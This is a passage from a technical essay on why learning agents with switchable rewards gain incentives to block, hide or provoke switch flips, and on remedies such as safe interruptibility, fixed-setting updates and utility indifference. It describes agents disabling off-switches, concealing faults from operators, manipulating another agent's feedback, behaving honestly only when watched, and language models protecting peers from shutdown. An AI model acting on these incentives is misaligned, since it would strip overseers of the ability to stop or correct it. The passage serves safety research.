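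The test can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present or how strong it is. If the carrier gets a reward of 1 per step for standing still, its control incentive is zero, yet the diagram still has a chain from the carrier's action through its switch to its reward.

Designers can remove the incentive by breaking the causal chain on either side of the switch. Locking the switch in a cabinet that no robot can open removes the arrow from the packer's action to the switch. The packer would still benefit from choosing the setting, which *Agent Incentives* calls positive "value of control", but it can no longer change it. This protects the switch only as long as the lock holds and the robots can't reach the operator.

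A designer can also break the causal link between the switch and the reward. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a recommender system that earns reward for clicks and can therefore gain by changing a user's opinions. The paper suggests rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. By analogy, a designer could reward the packer for the parcels it would have packed if the carrier had kept working. The carrier's switch would then have no effect on the packer's reward.

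*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how this repair can fail. Designers commonly train a model of a user on the user's past clicks. If recommendations have already changed how the user reacts, the model's predictions include those changes, and the system may still adapt to how people respond to influence. The original diagram doesn't show this because it leaves out where the prediction rule came from. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if no rules except those for the agents' decisions respond to other rules in the system.

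A human operator can easily violate this condition, because her rule for flipping switches is one of the rules it covers. After months of watching the robots, she may stop halting the carrier whenever the packer is nearby. Adam makes a similar adjustment when he decides not to brake close to Bob's car.

Drawing a separate diagram for each agent can also miss what the agents do together. Kenton and colleagues discuss actor-critic learning, in which a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action with the best estimate. The critic's objective is to predict accurately. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears not to be trying to influence its environment or its reward, though the actor and critic together clearly are. Kenton and colleagues say that the single-agent definition of a control incentive cannot be applied to the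 correct, two-agent diagram, and that a definition for several agents has yet to be developed.

### Acting on the switch, the signal or the operator

Agents can interfere with the switch, with what other agents observe of it, or with the person who decides when to flip it. Interfering with the switch includes preventing a flip, causing one, or reversing one the operator made.

Hiding the signal is mainly a multi-agent problem. If the carrier counts whatever reward is active, it has no reason to hide the signal from itself. After an unseen flip, it would keep working and earn nothing, while standing still would have been worth 2. The packer, however, gains 9 if the carrier doesn't see the flip, because the carrier then keeps bringing parcels. The operator's panel would show the switch in the position she chose, so checking the panel wouldn't reveal the problem. A carrier that was still learning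 might eventually notice that work no longer earned reward, but one that had finished training might not.

The carrier does gain by hiding the signal from itself if it judges the future by its present reward function. A later version of the carrier that never saw the flip would keep delivering parcels, which the present function rewards. A rival can also gain from a false signal, because the carrier stops competing for parcels if it believes its switch is on when it is off.

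Agents can influence the operator because her decisions depend on what she sees. A robot might conceal a fault, exaggerate the harm stopping would do or create a disturbance near a rival. A robot that works well also makes her less likely to halt it, but that isn't interference. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that puts extra effort into ensuring that a new agent it builds is corrigible, which may make its programmers less likely to press the button, for good reason. The control incentive measures what an agent gains from a lower chance of a flip, whether that comes from deception or from reassurance the operator would welcome.

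A penalty for interference deters only the kinds of interference it covers. If the packer is penalized 10 for touching the carrier's switch, it will leave the switch alone because it would gain only 9 by touching it. But it can still gain 9 by hiding the signal or misleading the operator. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for this reason. They argue that a penalty for deception leads an agent to look for ways to affect its programmers' beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that has no incentive to look for such loopholes.

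### Manipulating the feedback another agent learns from

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) is the closest published analysis of one agent changing another's reward function. It concerns reward learning, in which an agent doesn't know its reward function at first and infers it from what a person says or does. The person's feedback works much like a switch, so an agent that can influence the person can change what another agent learns to pursue.

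The paper's example has two teams, each with one human and one AI agent that share a reward function. The agents can make two types of vaccine. Team j's reward is

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type produced and θ_j, between 0 and 1, is how much the team's human favours the first type. Only the humans know their own θ. They state which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each.

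One team's agent can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds honest feedback from their own agent. That human does best to give in, so their agent doesn't learn what they want. The threatening agent has then changed the other agent's behaviour without directly interfering with it.

As a remedy, Ward and colleagues propose a "shared value prior", an assumption built into the agents that all the humans want similar things. An agent can then learn about its own reward from the other team's human, and it loses that information if it silences her. In their example, the prior prevents manipulation if the agents assume the two θ values differ by less than 1/18.

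That number follows from the payoffs. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to everyone. Making 90 of the first type is worth 90θ, which exceeds 50 only if θ is above 5/9, or 1/2 + 1/18. If the humans prefer different types, their θ values lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If those values are also less than 1/18 apart, neither human's preference is strong enough to make 90 of one type the better choice. Honest feedback from both humans then shows the agents that 50 of each is best for both teams.

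The paper acknowledges that the humans may not want similar things, that influencing a person may still be worth more than learning from her, and that an agent that values her information may interrogate her to get it. The value of that information also falls as the agent becomes more certain of its own reward. Commenting on Ward's longer informal account of the work, published online in 2022, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the remedy is therefore temporary at best, because an agent can start manipulating once it has learned what it can. Another reader pointed out that with many humans, an agent might learn enough from some and manipulate the rest.

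The remedy, which gives an agent a reason to learn about its own reward, seems even weaker for explicit switches. A robot that can read its reward function from the switch's current setting has nothing to learn about it from another team's operator, so it loses no such information by manipulating her.

Ward's online account also defines manipulation among several agents as influencing another's action in a way that leaves the other worse off. This definition would distinguish the robot that conceals a fault from the one that reports it, at least when the operator is the only person affected. Shah argued that it counts almost all communication with groups as manipulation, because a message that reaches many people will usually leave someone worse off.

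The same account proves that manipulation can make feedback useless as evidence. If a manipulator can make people behave in any way, and has no preference about who behaves in which way, a person's behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences. An observer who doesn't know whether someone is manipulating the person faces the same difficulty. Robots that suspect a rival of influencing a switch's operator therefore can't safely treat the switch's setting as evidence of what she wants.

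People may also manipulate each other's agents. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn from the ratings of several people, any of whom may misreport their preferences to get the behaviour they want. Under existing training methods, even one such person can make the system's behaviour arbitrarily bad for the group. In the worst case, methods that remove the reason to misreport perform k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people. A warehouse with several operators could face the same problem if it combined their requests to set one switch.

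### Do real systems protect each other?

An agent's objective may give it an incentive that it never acts on. For example, a packer that never discovers the control panel will not guard it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it, and adds that the incentive to manipulate people depends on a system's power to influence them. The analyses above are proofs and worked examples, and they do not measure how often trained agents guard one another's switches.

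The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), all eight models tested sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, without being told to. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with some of the same models, supports the finding.

This is weak evidence about agents with explicit switched rewards. The packer protects the carrier because it earns reward from the carrier's work, and it would benefit if a rival were halted. Nobody gave the language models a goal of keeping their peers running. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns in human data or have a general aversion to harming other agents. The replication fits that explanation, because it found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human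 employee from dismissal.

The finding does show that one system may protect another even when its designers gave it no reward for this. Robots controlled by language models might pick up such a tendency from human writing, but robots trained from scratch in a warehouse simulation would have no human writing to learn from. Equalizing the values of the two switch settings would remove the packer's reason to guard the carrier, but it might not affect a tendency that didn't come from the reward function.

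## Training agents to follow a switch without learning to avoid it

An incentive to interfere with a switch affects a trained agent only if the learning algorithm responds to it. Not all algorithms do, so designers have some control over whether it has an effect. But the agent first has to learn what to do under each setting, and this can fail for other reasons.

### One policy for every setting

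The obvious approach is to give each agent's policy the switch setting w as an input along with the state s. A small system can store a separate Q-value for every combination of state, setting and action, but a large one needs a neural network, which may generalize what it learns under one setting to others.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, built networks of this kind with goals in place of switch settings. Such a network estimates V(s, g), the value of state s to an agent with goal g. A network trained on a random half of the possible goal locations in a small grid gave useful estimates for the other half. In a grid with four rooms, a network trained on goals in three rooms could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. These tests were easier than learning by trial and error, because the researchers supplied the correct values for the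 training goals.

Switch settings are probably harder to generalize across than locations. Neighbouring locations need similar routes, so a network can interpolate between them. Two settings that differ in a single switch can require opposite behaviour, and agents that practise with each switch separately may learn little about what to do when both are on. The agents therefore need to practise the important settings.

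The networks also need to practise changing from one setting to another. In their usual training scheme, which *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) describes, each run keeps one goal throughout. A carrier trained this way would never see its switch turn on while it was carrying a parcel up a ramp. Flipping the switches at random moments during a run fixes this, provided there is enough time between flips to finish a task. With a 10% chance of a flip at each step, a 30-step delivery finishes without a flip only 4% of the time, compared with 74% when the chance is 1%.

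### Learning about every setting from one step

An agent that knows its reward function for every switch setting can use a single step of experience to update its Q-values for all the settings, as with reward machines.

For a single agent with a reward machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this kind of reuse still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof works because the machine's state affects the reward but not the environment's next state, so the imagined experiences are as representative as the real one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) relies on the same fact to replay experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal.

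Reusing experience can help a lot when there are many tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on four office tasks, such as delivering coffee without breaking any decorations, and repeated the experiment 60 times. Agents that reused experience quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally and far outperformed ordinary Q-learning. The advantage was smaller when an agent had only one task to learn. The researchers call ordinary Q-learning "hopeless" in a more complex world with ten tasks and rarer rewards.

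Reusing experience from one switch setting to train for another helps only if the agent sometimes does what the second setting rewards while pursuing the first. For example, a carrier that stands still learns nothing about how to deliver parcels, even if it recomputes the rewards for that experience.

With several agents, the convergence proof no longer covers independent learners. Suppose that, under a new setting, a carrier earns 1 for each empty crate the packer takes from it. While the switch is off, the packer takes 90% of the crates the carrier offers. Once the switch is on, the packer is usually busy elsewhere and takes only 10%. If the carrier learns equally from real steps and from steps replayed from the old setting, it will estimate the reward for offering a crate at 0.5, five times the true value. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) identifies the same kind of bias for a single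 agent that can't see its whole environment, because an experience possible in one machine state may be impossible in another. An independent learner has this problem because it can't see the other agents' actions.

### Rare settings and misleading cues

An agent has little reason to learn how to act under a switch setting that it rarely encounters. If the carrier's switch is on for 1% of training steps, a carrier that always works earns an average of 0.99 per step and one that obeys the switch earns 0.992. Random variation in training could easily hide a difference this small. If the switch is on for half the steps, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, and the difference is 50 times as large.

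Combinations of switches occur even less often. If ten switches are each on 1% of the time, a particular pair will be on together, with the other eight off, about once in 11,000 steps. An emergency switch therefore needs to be on much more often in training than in use.

An agent can also learn to follow something that accompanies the switch instead of the switch itself. If the supervisor always walks onto the floor before she halts the carrier, standing still whenever a person is near earns as much in training as obeying the switch. The problem appears only when she flips the switch from another room and the carrier keeps moving. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent but pursues a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

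*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies simple games in which a single agent controls a mouse. In two games about finding cheese, every training method produced agents that scored well on levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal called for the same behaviour. Other levels separated the two goals. In a game with keys and chests, for example, these levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting keys. Based on the levels that separated the goals, the paper concludes that the agents were capable of pursuing the substitute goal, though no training method had used that goal. The games had no switches, but the result suggests that a robot's good performance on ordinary runs is weak evidence of which signal it is following.

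If a random number generator flips the switches during training, agents can't learn to predict flips from the supervisor's movements, but they can still learn to infer them from other agents' behaviour. If the packer leaves its station every time the carrier's switch turns on, the carrier may learn to stop when the packer leaves. The packer could then keep the carrier working after a flip by staying where it is. To prevent this, designers could include training partners that ignore the switch or leave at random, so that only the switch reliably predicts the carrier's reward.

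### How ordinary learning produces avoidance

Suppose the carrier follows its switch correctly, and that while it works there is a 10% chance at each step that the operator halts it for good. A halted carrier's future is worth 2, so the value of working is

$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V + 0.1 \times 2)$$

which gives about 6.2. Without flips it would be 10, so avoiding them is worth about 3.8 to the carrier. It would give up two steps of work to disable the switch, though not three.

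Ordinary Q-learning reaches this value gradually, because its target on the step before a flip is only 2.8. Over many runs that begin with the switch off, an estimate that starts at 10 settles around 6.2.

The carrier can avoid flips without touching the switch. Suppose the operator can see one aisle from her desk but not another. Each step of work in the visible aisle earns 1 and has a 10% chance of causing a flip, while each step in the hidden aisle earns 0.7 and has no chance of causing one. The visible aisle is worth 6.2 and the hidden aisle 7, so the carrier learns to work in the hidden one.

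Training with purely random flips may conceal this problem. If flips are equally likely in both aisles, the carrier gains nothing by hiding, so it will appear to obey the switch without trying to avoid it. But it still estimates that a flip is a loss. If it keeps learning under an operator who halts only the robots she can see, it will move to the hidden aisle.

The random flips also make the carrier discount later rewards more heavily. A reward of 10 for a delivery ten steps away counts as 3.5 if the switch is left alone, but only 1.2 if there is a 10% chance at each step that a flip will stop the carrier on the way.

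### Looking ahead as if the switch will stay put

A small change to the update removes the loss. The full equation for the Q-value averages over the possible next settings w′, using the flip probabilities F. If the agent instead assumes that the setting will stay at w, only one term of that average remains:

$$Q(s,w,a) = R(s,a,w) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',w,a')$$

The corresponding learning rule, the fixed-setting rule, is ordinary Q-learning with w in place of w′ in its target. The agent still obeys the switch, because after a flip it chooses its next action using the Q-values for the new setting, but the flip does not lower the Q-value of its previous action.

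| | Ordinary update | Fixed-setting update |
|---|---|---|
| Target on a step before a flip | 2.8 | 10 |
| Value of the visible aisle | 6.2 | 10 |
| Value of the hidden aisle | 7 | 7 |
| Where the carrier works | Hidden aisle | Visible aisle |

For a single agent, each setting now defines an ordinary Markov decision process, so the standard convergence result for Q-learning applies to each setting. The result requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state under every setting, and that the switches affect only its rewards. It still holds if the operator decides when to flip a switch by watching the agent. The rule also makes it easy to reuse experience across settings, since the agent can perform the same update for every setting after each step.

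No published work appears to have tested this rule with human-operated switches. The most similar method is goal-conditioned learning, in which the goal actually stays the same throughout a run.

One drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for a flip. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run back and forth between two points. With an update that took the next machine state into account, the robot learned to slow down before each turn and completed about nine laps per run. When another method trained it to reach each point as fast as possible, regardless of what came next, it overshot the turns and completed about six. A carrier with the fixed-setting rule might likewise still be moving at full speed when its switch turns on.

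When there are several agents, each has to hold every switch fixed, not just its own. If the carrier doesn't see the packer's switch, a flip that halts the packer looks like a random loss, and the carrier will learn to avoid places where this often happens. If both robots see the carrier's switch and use the fixed-setting rule, neither records the carrier's halt as a loss. This is an advantage over fixing only the carrier's incentive.

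The rule also requires the training program to record the next state s′ before any agent reacts to the new setting. If the packer leaves in the same step as the flip, s′ already shows an empty station. If the carrier has learned that work is worth little without the packer, its target then falls even with w held fixed.

Finally, one agent that anticipates flips can lead the others to avoid them. Suppose the packer uses the ordinary update and must choose between a station in the visible aisle and one in the hidden aisle. It has the same rewards and risks as the carrier but earns nothing once the carrier halts, so its expected return is about 5.3 in the visible aisle and 7 in the hidden one. It moves to the hidden aisle. The carrier's update ignores flips, but the carrier earns reward only where the packer is, so it follows.

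### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Theorems about a closely related problem support having agents learn as if no intervention will occur. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When the robot goes out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it back inside. The designers want it to prefer carrying boxes, but the shutdowns give it a reason to stay indoors.

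Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function I that says when to interrupt, a policy π^INT that the robot follows when interrupted, and a number θ that limits how often the interruption takes effect. The robot's actual policy is then

$$\theta I\,\pi^{INT} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi$$

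where π is the policy it would otherwise follow. Roughly, the robot is safely interruptible if π still comes to choose the actions that would be best if no interruption ever happened again, however often people have interrupted it.

Ordinary Q-learning has this property for a single agent, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. Its update uses the best available next action, so it doesn't matter if a person forces the robot to do something else. A similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next:

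$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\,]$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for entering an aisle. Its best next action there is worth 10, but a person forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for entering the aisle is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that this difference can persist however long the robot learns. In their example, a robot with γ = 0.5 can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to another state where it earns 1 per step but people can interrupt it. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an interruption takes effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using an action drawn from the robot's own policy in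 the update, instead of the action the person imposed.

Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee requires the robot to ignore some interruptions early in training, because a robot that people always interrupt in the same place may never explore enough to learn what it should do there. The robot obeys each button press with probability θ. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, θ is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Ignoring button presses would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real robot, though a designer could train the robot in simulation first. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster.

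"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This counts against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist being stopped. The paper leaves open whether every learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible. An agent should also sometimes anticipate an interruption. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down what it is carrying beforehand. Teaching an agent to do this may need a completely different solution.

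### Safe interruptibility for several agents

Giving each agent a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't make the group safely interruptible. In the example of the two self-driving cars, nobody interrupts Bob's car. It could still learn to tailgate, even with a safely interruptible algorithm, because Adam's braking changes its rewards. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that Adam might deliberately use interruptions to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. Their definition is meant to protect against malicious operators as well as careful ones.

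Multi-agent systems also need a new definition because the single-agent one refers to an optimal policy, and in a Markov game no policy is optimal regardless of what the other agents do. The paper's definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, is about how the agents learn rather than what they end up doing. It has two conditions, which must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any policy that the interruptions impose.

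The first condition is that there is a way to raise θ towards 1 while the agents keep exploring, meaning they still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.

The second is that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given step:

$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\big) = P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\big)$$

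Here Q⁽ⁱ⁾ is agent i's table of Q-values. The equation means that once the current tables, the state and the action are known, knowing θ does not help predict agent i's next table. The action a_t is the joint action for a joint action learner and only the agent's own action for an independent learner.

The first condition is hard to meet in a large group, because the proof counts a step as exploration only if all the agents explore at once. If each of ten robots explores 10% of the time, that happens once in ten billion steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules are very slow and say that faster ones should work in practice, because the proof allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

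Joint action learners satisfy both conditions if they explore enough and use a "neutral" learning rule, meaning that, given the joint action and the current tables, interruptions affect neither the update nor the experience it uses. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof is that an interruption can change which joint action the agents take, but given that action, the reward and next state don't depend on why they took it. If Adam's car brakes and Bob's speeds up, a joint action learner in Bob's car records the result of that combination, whether Adam or his car chose to brake.

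This protects the Q-values but not necessarily the agent's choices. A joint action learner usually also estimates how often its partner takes each action, and interrupted actions can distort that estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the definition should then apply to any quantity the policy depends on.

Independent learners fail the second condition even in a very simple game. Two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. An interruption forces a to choose 0 and b to choose 1. Suppose b currently prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. It then chooses 0 with probability

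$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

which is also the probability that a earns a reward for choosing 0. With ε = 0.2, it is 10% without interruptions, 5% when θ = 0.5, and close to zero when θ is close to 1. Agent a can't see b's choice, so it learns that 0 is a bad action, although the combination of two zeros pays exactly what it always did.

The remedy is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to have all of them discard the step if one was. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with a neutral learning rule and enough exploration then satisfy both conditions. A switch that every agent can observe could provide this information.

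Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding data can introduce a bias of its own. If a program discards every step that ends in a certain state, the agents will learn that they can never reach that state. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because, in their model, the decision to interrupt comes before the result of the step, so the agents don't discard steps based on how they turned out.

The repair can also discard most of a group's experience. If each of ten robots has an independent 10% chance of being interrupted at each step, the group keeps only 35%. The guarantee covers only single steps, so interruptions can still push agents towards some states more than others. When a game has several stable outcomes, this can affect which one the agents settle on. The proofs also assume that agents store their Q-values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and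 warn that a network may learn too much from the states that interruptions lead to.

### Replaced actions and replaced rewards

These theorems are about interruptions, which replace an agent's actions. A reward switch replaces its rewards, and the theorems don't cover that.

When a person holds the carrier still, its reward function continues to reward work, so the carrier gets no reward for standing still. Q-learning can safely learn from this. When a switch changes the carrier's task to standing still, the carrier gets a reward of 0.2 for doing so. A carrier whose Q-values don't depend on w would mix the two results and get both tasks wrong.

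Discarding the steps on which the switch is on from training would preserve the carrier's learned delivery behavior, but the carrier would never learn what to do when halted. This might be acceptable if halting meant cutting the power, but it would defeat the purpose of a switch meant to make robots clear an aisle or stop machinery safely, because robots have to learn those tasks.

A designer could instead keep those steps and discard only the ones on which the setting changes. That can be dangerous if the operator changes the setting in response to what happens. Suppose a shortcut usually earns the carrier 2 but has a 10% chance of making it drop a parcel, for a reward of −20, so the average reward is −0.2. If the operator halts the carrier whenever it drops a parcel, and the program discards those steps, the shortcut appears to earn 2 every time. The fixed-setting rule avoids this because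 it keeps the reward and the next state and ignores only the change of setting.

### Experiments with modified actions

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested how a single agent responds when the action it takes differs from the one its policy chose. Their model covers interruptions, constraints, faulty motors and physical damage. They compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and repeatedly adjusts towards those that earn the most reward. "Virtual" Sarsa, like the repaired version above, updates its estimates using a next action drawn from its own policy, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the next action actually taken.

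Each algorithm trained in two small grid worlds, with 15 separate runs per algorithm. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disables its off-switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random.

| | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
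| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. An agent that ignores modifications to its actions leaves its off-switch alone, but it also ignores damage to itself. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies.

Langlois and Everitt suggest a way around the problem when the designer can choose how to record each kind of modification. If the program records the action the drunken agent intended, the random movement that follows counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. The same approach could work for switches. The carrier's program would treat a damaged wheel as part of the state s, so that the carrier learns to avoid damage, and would hold only the switch setting w fixed.

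A third experiment tested whether agents would deceive a supervisor. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could either complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in each. Whenever the agent entered the real task, the supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, she ended the run with a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent got the version of the task it had not chosen.

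In all 100 runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. With these rewards, that strategy earns −2.6 on average. Empirical Sarsa exploited the flaw in simulation, where nobody stopped it, and averaged 0.6. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, and averaged 2.7. An agent that always behaved honestly would have earned 1.8.

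Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. An agent that earns less under supervision may be easier to correct. For reward switches, their result is a reason for caution about methods that score a policy by its total reward over a whole run. If some runs include flips, such a method will favour policies that avoid flips, even if the agent has no representation of the switch.

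### Diverting an interrupted agent into a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the learning algorithm. When a person presses the button, the agent's sensors and motors disconnect from the robot and connect to a simulation of the same task. The agent keeps earning simulated reward while the person steers the real robot to safety by remote control.

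Returning the agent to the real world takes two stages, because the robot may now be far from its work and the agent would lose reward on the way back. First, a non-learning copy of the agent drives the robot back while the original continues to learn in the simulation. Then, once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the original replaces the copy.

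Riedl and Harrison tested this in a grid world with a single Q-learning agent. The agent received a reward of 10 per step in one cell and −1 elsewhere, while a simulated person walked around and occasionally pressed the button. Each of the 10,000 trials lasted 1,000 steps. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967. When the interruptions began only after training, it didn't resist them and earned 5,655. When they occurred during training, it learned to disable the button and earned 9,945.

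With the simulation, the agent earned the full reward of 9,967 and left the button alone, even though the robot spent 263 steps away from its work. Without the two-stage return, it earned 9,758 and still left the button alone. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being in other cells, the agent disabled the button every time without the two-stage return, but didn't disable it when trained with it.

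The method needs a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality. Such a simulation is easy to build for a grid world but much harder for a warehouse. If the simulated task were easier than the real one, the agent might learn to get itself interrupted. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the method always works, and they say it offers no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and modify its own circuits or code.

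With several agents, the simulation would have to include the others and predict their behavior while they are still learning. The simulation would also protect only the agents inside it. If the carrier enters the simulation, the packer still sees a halted robot and loses its real reward, so it can still learn to guard the button. Moving the packer into the simulation too would stop its real work whenever anyone halted the carrier. The method is also little use for giving a robot a new task, because a person has to control the robot remotely while its own skills are being used in the simulation.

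## Compensating agents so that a flip costs them nothing

The carrier has a reason to guard its switch because a flip lowers the value of its future rewards from 10 to 2. The fixed-setting rule and the simulation both keep that loss out of what an agent learns. A designer could instead compensate the carrier with a reward of 8 at the moment of the flip, so that its total is 10 whether or not the operator flips the switch.

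Researchers call this kind of compensation utility indifference, where utility is the score an agent gives to a whole outcome, such as its discounted sum of rewards. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI system whose goals nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives if it misbehaves. Normally the system would try to take control of the explosives first. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. The designers could arrange this without understanding the system's goals, because the adjustment is a simple calculation on its utility function.

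### The payment at a flip

Suppose agent i arrives in state s′ just as a flip changes the setting from w to w′. Its compensatory reward is

$$P_i = V_i(s',w) - V_i(s',w')$$

The carrier receives compensation of 10 − 2 = 8. Its control incentive, which compares its prospects with and without the flip, becomes 0.9 × (10 − 2 − 8) = 0.

Adding the old value removes the reason to block a flip, and subtracting the new value removes the reason to cause one. If standing still earned 1.5 per step, the payment would be 10 − 15 = −5, and the carrier's total would again be 10. After the flip, the carrier stands still because its new reward function rewards that, and the payment doesn't affect this behavior because it doesn't depend on what the carrier does then.

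The compensation has to be the right amount. If the program gives 2 too much, the carrier gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from a flip and has a reason to seek one. If it gives 2 too little, the carrier has an equally strong reason to prevent one. The program has to recalculate the amount at each flip, since the carrier with the damaged wheel would need only 6 − 2 = 4.

If the operator can reverse a flip, the carrier must give back the 8 when she restarts it. Suppose she halts it for one step. It receives 8, earns 0.2 for standing still, and then loses 8 as the value of its future reward goes back up to 10. The total is 8 + 0.2 + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 10, the same as if she had never halted it, so it can't gain from being switched off and on.

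Armstrong's original version concerned a single event, such as an explosion. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended it to a change of goals, which is what a reward switch needs. When an agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt v, its utility becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{change}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no change})$$

plus constants left over from earlier changes. The paper proves that a single agent of this kind fully pursues u before the signal and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

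The formula compares the agent's average reward if the change happens with its average reward if it doesn't. If the agent is certain that the change will happen, the second average covers only impossible outcomes, and calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong's solution is to send the signal that triggers the change through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. If the robot maximizes its reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough. A compensating reward when it changes jobs cancels whatever it could gain at the bar, so it gives wristbands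 only to guests who look old enough.

For a Q-learning agent, compensation turns out to be the fixed-setting rule in another form. If the program calculates the payment from the agent's own estimates, the target on the step before a flip is

$$r + \gamma\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',w',a') + P_i\Big] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',w,a')$$

because the estimates for the new setting cancel. The two methods therefore share their strengths and weaknesses. The advantage of compensation is that it also applies to an agent that plans ahead with a model of the world, where there may be no learning rule to change.

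### Paying every agent for every switch

No published work appears to extend this formula to several agents, but the extension follows from the definition of value. The packer loses 10 when the carrier's switch turns on, so the program has to add 10 to its reward. Each of the two rival carriers gains 5 when the operator halts the other, so the program has to subtract 5 from its reward.

The program therefore needs an amount for every pair of agent and switch. If ten robots have one switch each, there are 100 pairs, and in 90 of them the switch belongs to another robot. A single payment to the whole team can't replace these amounts. If the carrier and the packer both received 8, the packer would gain 1.8 by preventing the flip, and if both received 10, the carrier would gain 1.8 by causing it.

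The program can't add the amounts for different switches, either. Suppose the packer has its own switch, which gives it a reward of 0.2 per step for standing still. Flipping only the carrier's switch lowers the value of the packer's future reward by 10, and flipping only the packer's switch lowers it by 8. If the operator flips both, the packer's future reward is worth 2 and it needs only 8 in compensation, so adding the two amounts would overcompensate it by 10. The program has to compare the complete old setting with the complete new one.

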